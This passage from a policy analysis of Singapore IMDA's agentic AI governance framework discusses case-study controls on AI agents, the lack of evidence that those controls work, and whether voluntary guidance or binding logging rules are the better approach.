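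One of the case studies even departs from least privilege. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents around the clock and gives them as much information as possible so that they can coordinate work across teams. It gave its agent for outsiders a separate memory because the risk was greater. But the internal agents choose what goes into this memory, so the company relies on them to keep its secrets out. Employees also read outsiders' messages before the agent receives them, which adds real protection, but the company expects to end this check as the agent improves. This would be safer if ordinary software limited the memory to documents that staff had already approved for publication.

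The bigger weakness is the lack of results on how well the controls work. Version 1.5 contains 14 case studies from companies and government agencies, besides IMDA's own on OpenClaw. Only two include before-and-after figures. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, and Cyber Sierra reports the time its system saved on questionnaires. Both figures measure the benefit of using an agent, not whether the controls worked. None of the 14 includes figures for how many wrong actions a control prevented, how many got through or how much legitimate work it blocked.

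IMDA's way of collecting cases makes such figures unlikely. It invites organisations to submit their own experience as examples of responsible deployment, so a company whose agent had lost customers' money would have little reason to apply. Several contributors also sell the product they describe. The Google and GovTech trials are more informative because they include things that went wrong. IMDA could improve the next version by asking every contributor how many actions the agent took, how many the control stopped, and how many of the stopped actions should have gone ahead.

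### Voluntary guidance and binding rules

The main argument for voluntary guidance is that it can change quickly. IMDA revised its framework within four months of the launch, and MCP's rules for servers changed two months after that. A law that specified technical measures in January might by then have required the wrong ones. Companies are probably also more willing to describe their methods when doing so can't lead to a fine. MDDI presents the framework as part of a balanced approach that sets guardrails and leaves room for innovation.

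However, careful companies are the most likely to follow voluntary advice, and they need it least. Compliance is also hard to check, because much of the framework lists things organisations "could" do or "should consider". One company might block all outgoing traffic while another only tells its agent not to share data, and both could say they had considered the framework. Accredited testing firms could expose the difference, but only if they have definite requirements to test against. IMDA's new testing guide may provide some.

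Guidance can also become an obligation without a new law. MLex's *Singapore uses OpenClaw case study to signal AI governance risks* (2026) interprets the case study as a sign of what regulators will expect, including strict access controls and human oversight for high-risk uses. This is a regulatory news service's interpretation, not an IMDA announcement. Banks are closer to facing such expectations than shops are, because Singapore has proposed separate AI risk guidelines for financial institutions, which Conventus Law describes as setting out what regulators expect. A large customer can also make the framework binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract.

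The argument for a binding rule is strongest for logs. A shop that chooses a poor sandbox or a high refund limit bears much of the loss itself, so it has a reason to choose well. But it may even gain from keeping poor records, because a customer who was wrongly refused can't prove it. A short rule could require companies to record the agent's release, the information it used and the result for every decision that affects somebody outside the company, and to keep those records for as long as that person can dispute the decision.
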